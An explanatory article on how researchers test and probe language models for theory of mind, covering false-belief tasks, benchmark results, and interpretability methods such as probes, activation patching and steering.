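# How neural networks represent what other agents believe

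## Belief, knowledge and fact, and how they are looked for inside a network

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to agents and use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists began to test chimpanzees for it in the 1970s and children in the 1980s. In the 2020s researchers gave similar tests to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many of these tests are based on the same short story.

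Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble when she comes back?

Adults say Sally will look in the basket, although the marble is in the box. To give that answer, they have to distinguish where the marble is, which is a fact, from where Sally believes it is. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. They add that believing a claim typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. Sally regards it as true that the marble is in the basket, so she will go to the basket. According to *Propositional Attitudes* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be; otherwise it is false.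 Sally's belief was true when she left the room and became false when Anne moved the marble, though nothing in Sally's mind had changed.

Knowledge requires more than belief. As *The Analysis of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody can know something false, so if Anne knows that the marble is in the box, then it is in the box. Sally knew where the marble was when she left, but after the move she only believes it is in the basket, however sure she feels. Most philosophers also think a belief must be properly justified to count as knowledge, and few think that justification and truth together are always enough, since a justified belief can be true by luck. Research on belief tracking seldom needs these refinements, but it does need the point that a fact can hold without anyone being aware of it, like the result of a coin toss that nobody checks. In a story,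 the narration establishes the facts, including those that no character has noticed.

Perspective-taking is working out what another agent can see or has witnessed, as distinct from what one knows oneself. In Sally's case, it means recognising that she did not see the move, which is a step towards working out what she believes. Children begin to do this before they can pass tests like Sally's. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had missed the event.

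An attributed belief is what a system represents an agent as believing, whether or not it is true. A child who answers "basket" has attributed a belief to Sally. Whether a neural network also has beliefs of its own is a separate question, and philosophers have proposed different criteria for it.

### Why the test needs a false belief

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, an adult chimpanzee, four 30-second videotapes of an actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. After each tape, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem.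 Premack and Woodruff thought she was attributing a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they conceded that this experiment could not prove it. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place.

Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper saw a more general difficulty. When a belief is true, reporting the belief gives the same answer as reporting reality. Bloom and German give the example of an animal that sees chocolate in a basket and expects another animal, which is searching for food, to look there. The prediction is right, but the first animal could have based it on the chocolate's location alone, without thinking about the other's mind. The belief and reality have to differ before an observer can tell from the answer which one the predictor used.

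Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test on this reasoning in 1983. In their stories, a protagonist puts an object in one place, and someone moves it while the protagonist is away. In this test, called the false-belief task, an agent misses a change in the world, and the correct answer follows the agent's outdated belief. According to the study's abstract, as reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the original place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 to give it to children with autism, and their version, with Sally and Anne, became the standard one.

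Subjects cannot pass a false-belief test by reporting reality, but other shortcuts may still work. Medical Xpress (2021) reported on research suggesting that four- and five-year-olds can pass with three crude rules: seeing leads to knowing, people who cannot see something do not know about it, and people who do not know always do the wrong thing. With two containers, these rules give the right answer because the wrong container is the one where the protagonist left the object. When the researchers added a third container, the children guessed at chance between the two empty ones, because they had worked out that the protagonist would go wrong but not where.

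Failure is hard to interpret too. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, remember both locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Bloom and German point to a companion task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail that as well, so they may fail the Sally task for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. Bloom and German concluded that success on the false-belief task is informative but failure is not necessarily so. The three-container result shows that even success depends on how the experimenter built the story.

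### Five conditions for tracking another mind

No formal definition of theory of mind in machines is generally accepted. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticizes earlier projects for building partial models without a formal definition, and proposes a new one. The five conditions below are only working tests, and each checks for a problem that can occur without the others.

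1. The system ties each belief to its holder. "Basket" belongs to Sally and "box" to Anne. A system that has stored both locations but lost track of whose is whose can only guess.

2. The content of a belief can differ from the facts, and differ in a definite way. Sally is not just ignorant of where the marble is; she takes it to be in the basket. The children who guessed between two empty containers fell short here.

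3. A belief changes only with what its holder witnesses or hears from others. If Anne telephones Sally to confess, Sally's belief should change, and if Anne keeps quiet it should not. *UserHarness* (2026), a method that prompts a language model to keep a ledger of each agent's situation, turns this into explicit rules: observing a change updates a belief, and not observing it preserves the old one. Sometimes a text states a belief outright ("Sally thinks the marble is in the basket"), which makes it an asserted belief. A derived belief is one that the reader must infer from what the agent witnessed, as in the original story. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to label every belief in a narrative, draws a similar line between explicit and implicit beliefs and also asks for the source of each, such as perception, memory, testimony or inference.

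4. Beliefs can nest. Anne may believe that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. A nested belief is a belief about another agent's belief, and its order is the number of agents in the chain, here two. Logicians describe such chains with models built from possible worlds. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of embedding were enough to make people uncomfortable.

5. The belief guides later predictions and actions. Wimmer and Perner continued their stories by having the protagonist set out either to deceive a rival or to help a friend. Someone who wants to mislead a rival, and is wrong about where the object is, will send the rival to the place where it really is. Of the children who had the protagonist's belief right, 85% worked this out, and also saw that the friend would go to the empty place.

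A system may meet some of these conditions and fail others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading language models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes to a test's format can disrupt their performance, and that a model that correctly states another agent's mental state does not always act accordingly. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that false-belief stories are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might succeed by recalling a story or its outline. Behaviour alone cannot rule this out, which is the main reason to examine what happens inside the network.

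### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. A vector x leaves a layer as x + a + m, where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from a small network that processes each position separately. The residual stream is this running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to.

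Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. A head computes a "query" vector q at the current position and a "key" vector k at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position. The weight on each position is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the weights add up to one. In the Sally story, a head at the end of the question could in principle form a query that matches positions where earlier layers have stored something about Sally, and copy that information to the end of the question. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model that Sahin and colleagues study, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all.

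After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. "Basket" is more likely than "box" if its logit is higher. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the network's computations on the story's tokens cannot depend on a question that follows the story.

### Probes, interchange interventions and steering

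A probe is a small classifier researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it runs. In the simplest case, they record the residual-stream vector h at some layer for many stories, label each story by where Sally believes the marble is, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b gives the label. They then test the probe on new stories. The choice of stories matters for the same reason it did with children. If Sally watches every move in the training set, her belief always matches the facts, so a probe meant to read her belief may have learned to read the marble's actual location instead.

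A successful probe can show that information about a property is present in readable form at a certain place in the network, but not that the network uses it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about what to conclude from the presence of information alone. One way to check for use is to delete what the probe reads and see whether behaviour suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier finding from such deletions that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the task. A failed probe also proves little, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, a network may hold information in a form that a linear classifier like the one above cannot extract.

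To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In an interchange intervention, or activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and replace some of the activations in one run with those from the other. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Their first input included a question about the belief of a character who wasn't in the story, so the right answer was "unknown". In the second input, the story included the character. They copied residual-stream vectors from the second run into the first, layer by layer and token by token, to find where this changed the answer from "unknown" to the contents of a cup, such as beer. The vectors at those places carry information from the story that the network uses to produce the answer.

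An interchange intervention can show that the replaced activations affect the output, but it cannot by itself show what information they carry. The two inputs may differ in several ways, so a researcher who wants to isolate a belief has to choose pairs that differ in little else. The results can also disagree with those of a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports two kinds of disagreement in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from tokens that no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them.

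Steering means adding a chosen vector to a network's activations to change its output. The vector may come from a probe, whose weights define a direction in activation space. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used such directions both to measure and to intervene. The vector may also come from subtraction: Sahin and colleagues averaged the final token's residual stream over false-belief prompts and over true-belief prompts, and took the difference v. They then replaced an activation x with x + βv or x − βv. The strength β needs some tuning, because a weak push changes nothing and a strong one can spoil the output. A fair test also compares v with control vectors of the same length. Steering can show that a push along a direction is enough to change the answer, but not that the network relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

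### A running record, or an answer on demand

Two different designs would give the right answer about Sally. One keeps a running state for each agent and updates it after each sentence. When Anne moves the marble, the entries for the world and for Anne change, but Sally's stays the same. Answering the question then only requires looking up Sally's entry. Some programs built around language models work like this. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes one, PDDL-Mind, that translates a story into formal states and actions and records who has seen or heard what.

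The other design keeps no such record. When a question arrives, the system goes back to the text and works out where Sally last saw the marble. The two designs give the same answers about simple stories but can give different answers to harder questions. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) asks models what an agent believed before a given turn in a conversation. A running record that overwrites old entries no longer contains that answer, but a system that goes back to the text can still work it out.

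The designs also differ in what a researcher should find inside the network. A running state covers every agent and object, whatever the question turns out to be. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested for such a state in a setting without agents. Their texts describe seven boxes with objects in them, then a series of operations ("Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2"), and end with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained one set of probes on the residual stream at that last token to read which box each object was in, and another to read only whether an object was in the box named at the end. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 0.12. The probes for the one box came close to 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The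 contents of that box also did not develop step by step from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues concluded that the models gather the relevant pieces in parallel once the question is clear.

This way of working can cause errors. When an object is removed from a box, the models the researchers studied use a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not just in that box. The researchers used this to predict errors that they then observed. A similar shortcut for beliefs would rule out the basket as the place Sally will look because Anne had emptied it, even though Sally didn't see her do so.

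The result does not rule out that transformers can keep a running state. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites small transformers that were trained only on sequences of rearrangements and developed structured parallel procedures for following them. It adds that this leaves open whether language models use anything similar when they process ordinary text. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models could avoid step-by-step tracking because every operation explicitly named its object. Their probes were also linear, so they could have missed a record stored in a nonlinear form.

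A network can also fall between the two designs. In the belief stories of Prakash and colleagues, the network stores information at particular tokens about who did what, before any question has appeared, and retrieves it when the question comes. A probe applied at the end of the story might then find no finished answer to "where does Sally think the marble is?", even though the network has already stored the information needed to answer it.

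## What false-belief tests show about language models

Leading language models now say where Sally will look for her marble almost without error. Some researchers take this as evidence that the models track beliefs. The argument needs four premises:

1. Models answer false-belief questions correctly.
2. They have not memorised the answers.
3. No shortcut that leaves beliefs out would produce the same answers.
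4. What a model says about an agent's belief also guides what it does.

The evidence supports some of these much better than others.

### Correct answers

The psychologist Michal Kosinski opened the debate in February 2023 with the preprint *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He used two kinds of story. One has the same plot as Sally's, with John putting a cat in a basket and going to school, and Mark then moving the cat to a box. The other is about a misleading container. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, but she can't see inside.

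Kosinski had models complete sentences about each story and recorded the probability they gave each word. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For what Sam believes is in the bag, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. For what she finds when she opens it, the model gave "popcorn" 100%, and for where John will look for the cat, it gave "basket" 98%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the model scored 93% overall, about the level of a nine-year-old.

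Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have given to children for decades. He took the first view.

The results held up in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), a larger comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people on several tests. Both the people and the models scored close to the maximum on false-belief stories. The study also included control stories in which the second character moves some other object, so the first character's belief stays true. A model that just names the last place mentioned would fail these, but one that always names the place where the first character left the object would pass, because that is the right answer in both kinds of story.

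### New stories with an old plot

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that critics suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the classic stories. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new stories with different details, and the models scored nearly perfectly on these too. For the 2024 version of Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. Keller and Eisenmann also cite *ToMBench* (2024), a broader set of theory-of-mind questions written from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

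Recall of particular texts therefore cannot explain the scores, but models might still score well by recalling the plot that nearly all these stories share. Some models even identify this plot. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that those steps included remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test".

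### Small changes that reverse the right answer

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, tested for shortcuts by changing Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer has a false belief. In one version, the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn through the plastic, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn, whatever the label says. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

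The model was inconsistent about this. When completing a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it favored "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported an error here too, but then found that a stray double space in the prompt had made the model favor "chocolate".

The transparent bag reveals when a model relies on a rule such as "when label and contents differ, the character believes the label". Each of Ullman's other changes detects a different rule, or the same rule in a different place. The percentages below are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief.

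| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Shortcut that would explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate, 98% | A character believes any text in front of her |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her | chocolate, 97% | A label outranks what others have said |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate, 87% | The last thing a character reads decides her belief |
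| The cat's containers are transparent | first container, 94% | Someone who was away keeps the old belief, whatever is in plain view |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | basket, 97% | The same, even after the person has looked |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket, 97% | Someone who was away knows nothing of what happened |
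| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket, 99% | Characters think the object is where it is not |

The last row shows the most serious error. Mark put the cat in the box himself, but the model still attributed John's false belief about the cat's location to him, so it had not kept track of who held that belief.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. Someone who answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, and an average score of 99% would hide that. Natalie Shapira and colleagues argued similarly in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it. *ToMBench* describes the criticism as a charge that models rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to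 accompany the right answer in the test. *FANToM* (2023), another benchmark, cites the Shapira group's finding that models fell short of people across various tests.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that words such as "sees" or "thinks" in a story can let a model answer correctly by relying on keywords, and that the SimpleToM benchmark leaves such words out for this reason.

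A general bias towards treating characters as ignorant can also look like skill. In one story from Strachan and colleagues' faux pas test, Lisa calls a friend's curtains horrible, and the model is asked whether she knew they were new. The correct answer in this test is always that the speaker didn't know, and Llama 2 scored higher than people. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker's remark implied that she did know, and Llama 2 treated these no differently from neutral ones. GPT-4, by contrast, scored below people because it kept replying that the story didn't give enough information, but when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it was right every time.

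The same bias may affect newer models on Sally-type stories. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of such stories that includes characters with true beliefs. On its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions. With less reasoning, it scored 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown the improvement from more reasoning but not the drop on true beliefs.

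### People fail some of them too

Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Nobody would conclude that these people lack theory of mind, so failing such a story doesn't prove that a model lacks it. People and models may still fail for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues note that a person who fails the transparent-container story may be following a familiar script, or may not have considered what transparency implies.

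Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate these explanations for language models. They made small changes to the transparent-bag story, each to test one hypothesis about the error. The results suggested that models often miss the common-sense inference that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out such inferences. In those cases the model could work out the belief once it had the right premise about what Sam saw. These errors are failures of perspective-taking more than of belief attribution, though a system needs both to track beliefs in ordinary situations.

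Newer models handle most of the alterations correctly. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since the originals may now be in the training data, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on every story about a misleading label and on those where someone tells the absent character about the move. With reasoning off, it lost points on most of these stories.

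All the models still failed when an object moved from the top of one container to the top of another, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit when the containers were transparent. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude went through the events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the task requires picturing the scene, which is trivial for people and hard to replace with reasoning in words. That may be part of the reason, but the same models did well on the transparent-bag principle. They failed where the story most resembled Sally's, which fits the plot explanation at least as well as the picturing one.

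### How far language statistics go

Researchers can also approach the shortcut problem by asking how much of people's success the patterns of language could explain. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning. A language model's predictions measure how predictable each answer is from text alone. If that predictability fully accounted for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough for theory of mind. If it didn't, people would seem to rely on more than exposure to language.

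In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models from five families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. They used 192 short passages, with 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In each passage, one character puts an object in a start location, and another moves it to an end location while the first character is either present or away. The passages also varied in which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence said that the first character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it there.

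For each passage the researchers computed the log odds of the two possible endings:

log P(start location) − log P(end location)

The result should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it. Unlike in Strachan and colleagues' controls, the right answer depends on what the character saw, so a model that always chooses the same location can't score above 50%.

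In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models reached 74.5%, the same figure that *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) had reported for GPT-3 on these passages. People scored 82.7%. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the best performer had 13 billion parameters and beat a 32-billion-parameter model from its own family. Neither the amount of training text nor fine-tuning to follow instructions made a significant difference to accuracy. In a separate test of seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, all were sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored above 73.4%.

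Trott and colleagues then used each model's log odds to predict what 613 people had answered. For all 41 models, the prediction improved when they added whether the character had witnessed the move. So the models' language statistics explained only part of people's sensitivity to what the character knew. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

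Both people and models were more likely to choose the outdated location when the last sentence used "thinks" rather than "looks for", even though the character's knowledge was the same. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for models. People often say "John thinks" when John may be wrong, and a model can learn that association from text. In this case, the statistics of language could account for the whole effect in people.

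The study provides little evidence about the most capable systems. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because they could not inspect how those models were trained, and they measured the probability of the next words without letting the models reason first. The study does show that sensitivity to what a character saw is a matter of degree, and that many models that write fluently have little of it.

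### Saying and doing

Anyone who can predict where Sally will look should be able to act on that prediction, for instance by leaving her a note in the basket. Researchers take this link between prediction and action for granted in people. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers can't take it for granted in language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they test only predictions. The paper distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent by responding rationally to its behaviour.

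Their main experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure a player's regret, the difference between the reward r* of the best possible player and the reward r that the player actually gets, summed over all rounds t:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Against a partner who always plays rock, the best player always chooses paper and earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 point per round. The researchers also had each model predict the partner's next move, and calculated the regret of a player who always made the best reply to the predicted move.

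| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move its opponent made but played only about as well as a player choosing at random. A random mix is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but there is no reason to keep using it against one that has played rock fifty times. Even when the prompt stated the partner's actual next move, Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn everything from play.

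The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, in contrast, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. Its skill did not carry over to a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on the model's own. With that partner, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.91 per round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other. However, their experiment is about actions, and a player can predict that its partner will play "rock" again without attributing any belief to the partner.

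Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested directly whether models can act to change what others believe. They gave models a goal, such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is not, to achieve by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. They adapted the scenes from ExploreToM, a generator of false-belief stories. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people, although its results varied more across settings than people's did.

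In tasks with false-belief goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth of its odds when it only had to answer questions about the same beliefs. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between answering and acting. The gap Riemer and colleagues described is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and it was largely absent for GPT-5 on this task.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues found a similar result with games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), which compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer is played by an algorithm that adapts to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 matched them only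 when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice first, which raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. In rock, paper, scissors against opponents with three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people.

Here too, higher payoffs did not always come with accurate predictions. The same prompt raised the payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, although the model predicted the employer's choice less accurately than a coin toss would. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often earned more, so the prompt may have helped some models by making them less repetitive, without improving their understanding of the opponent.

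### Scores in 2026

The standard stories no longer separate the leading models. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all had perfect scores on Sally's story and on versions about what one character believes another believes. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let one's own knowledge distort one's judgement of what others believe. GPT-5 showed no sign of the bias, giving about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that actually held the object. The older GPT-4o was erratic. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this might be easier for a machine because a person has to set aside their own view of the world to answer, while a language model may have no such view.

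Models still make many errors on harder tests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models available in September 2026 on 1,800 questions about higher-order beliefs. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. These runs did not use the models' extended thinking, so they do not show the models' best performance. A method called HOPTRACE raised all four scores to between 70% and 73%.

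Models that also process images can fail simpler tests. In a task from *CoMMET* (2026), an object is in one of two places, and a child looks where she believes it is and does not find it. The models often answered incorrectly when asked where the object really is.

### What no score can settle

Ullman argued in 2023 that even if a model passed all of these tests and every alteration anyone could think of, one could still deny that it has theory of mind while regarding the tests as valid for children. People judge minds partly by what produces the behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a motion detector that plays a recording of the same words. Children also encounter far less language than a model does in training, so they are less likely to pass by having absorbed a huge number of similar examples.

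Riemer and colleagues think it matters little in practice whether a model represents another agent's belief or relies on some variable that goes together with it. The model's predictions would be just as good either way, but only as long as the variable and the belief go together. Ullman's stories worked because they broke the link between being absent and being mistaken, and nobody can list in advance all the links that a new situation might break.

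More tests would expose more failures, but developers could also train models on them. Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating altered stories for this reason. Models trained on its output would pass, but researchers would know no more than before about what those models had learned.

Even when a model passes a test it has never seen, its success has several possible explanations. Sahin and colleagues list three for success on the standard stories: circuitry specialised for reasoning about other minds, memorised story structures, and general-purpose computations that would work equally well on problems that don't involve minds. All three produce the answer "basket" and differ only in how the network computes it.

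## Reading agents' beliefs from a model's activations

If a language model answers "basket" because it has worked out what Sally believes, its activations should contain some information about her belief before it answers. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes to look for this information in two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The probes could read what a story's protagonist believes and, separately, what an all-knowing reader believes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this to mean that the model represents the two perspectives separately. Whether the results support that interpretation depends on what else in the stories could have produced them.

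### Two labels for each statement

The stories come from BigToM, a dataset that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues generated with GPT-4 in 2023. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about what the pitcher contains and gave it two labels, one for whether it is true according to Noor and one for whether it is true for the reader.

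| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor | True for the reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

They gave the model the story and the statement, without a question, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they then fitted a logistic regression:

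ŷ = σ(x·w + b)

Here x is the head's output, w a list of weights and b a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so ŷ is the estimated probability that the statement is true from the chosen perspective. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy, which for a statement with label y (1 for true, 0 for false) is

−y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

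The loss is small when the probe assigns a high probability to the right label, and large when it assigns a high probability to the wrong one. Each head had one probe for Noor's label and another for the reader's. Another probe predicted both labels at once by scoring each of the four rows in the table and converting the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In Mistral, probes could predict the reader's label from many heads, and the best reached 97.8% accuracy on stories outside the training set, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Most heads did no better than chance on the protagonist's label, but a group in the middle layers did, and the best of them reached 78.3%. The best four-way probe identified the correct combination of the two labels 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. DeepSeek's heads were also biased towards the reader's perspective.

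### What else could produce these accuracies

The reader's label depends only on the statement, because in every story the true statement is the one that describes the situation after the change. "Almond milk" is true for the reader whether or not Noor saw the swap. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the change is nearly always a mishap, such as a monkey eating the mangoes, a cat crushing the tomatoes, or the flowers wilting overnight. A probe could therefore score well by distinguishing statements about bad outcomes from statements about good ones, without using the story at all. So 97.8% is weak evidence that the model represents what is in the pitcher separately from Noor's belief about it.

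Noor's label is harder to get this way. It depends on both whether the statement matches the pitcher and whether Noor saw the swap, and neither fact predicts it alone. If a head carried a separate signal for each fact but never combined them, a linear probe on that head could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against this figure, and all ten were reliably above it, by about three percentage points. Some heads therefore seem to carry the combination, which is the best evidence in the study for an attributed belief.

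The four-way probe requires less of the network, although it looks more impressive. Two facts determine which row applies: whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. A head that represented these facts separately would score well even if nothing in the network worked out what Noor believed.

The labels also cannot show that the belief is tied to Noor. The coworker knows about the swap in both versions and so is never mistaken about it. A signal for "somebody here is mistaken" would therefore fit the labels as well as one for "Noor is mistaken". Separating the two signals would require stories in which two characters are wrong in different ways.

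### Steering with the probes' weights

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found affect the model's answers. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to each head's output while the model wrote its answer. Each vector pointed along the probe's weights and was scaled to how much the activations normally vary in that direction.

Pushing Mistral's activations along the direction for the protagonist's belief barely changed its accuracy on false-belief questions, which went from 33% to 30%. A random direction left accuracy at 33%. Pushing against the direction for the reader's belief raised it to 49%. Using the four-way probe's weights for "true for the protagonist, false for the reader" as the direction raised it most, to 66%.

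The direction that is best for reading what Noor believes differs from the one that is best for changing what the model says about her. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reader's signal may overpower the protagonist's. The model's answer may also depend on other activations, and the probe may have found information the model does not use at this point.

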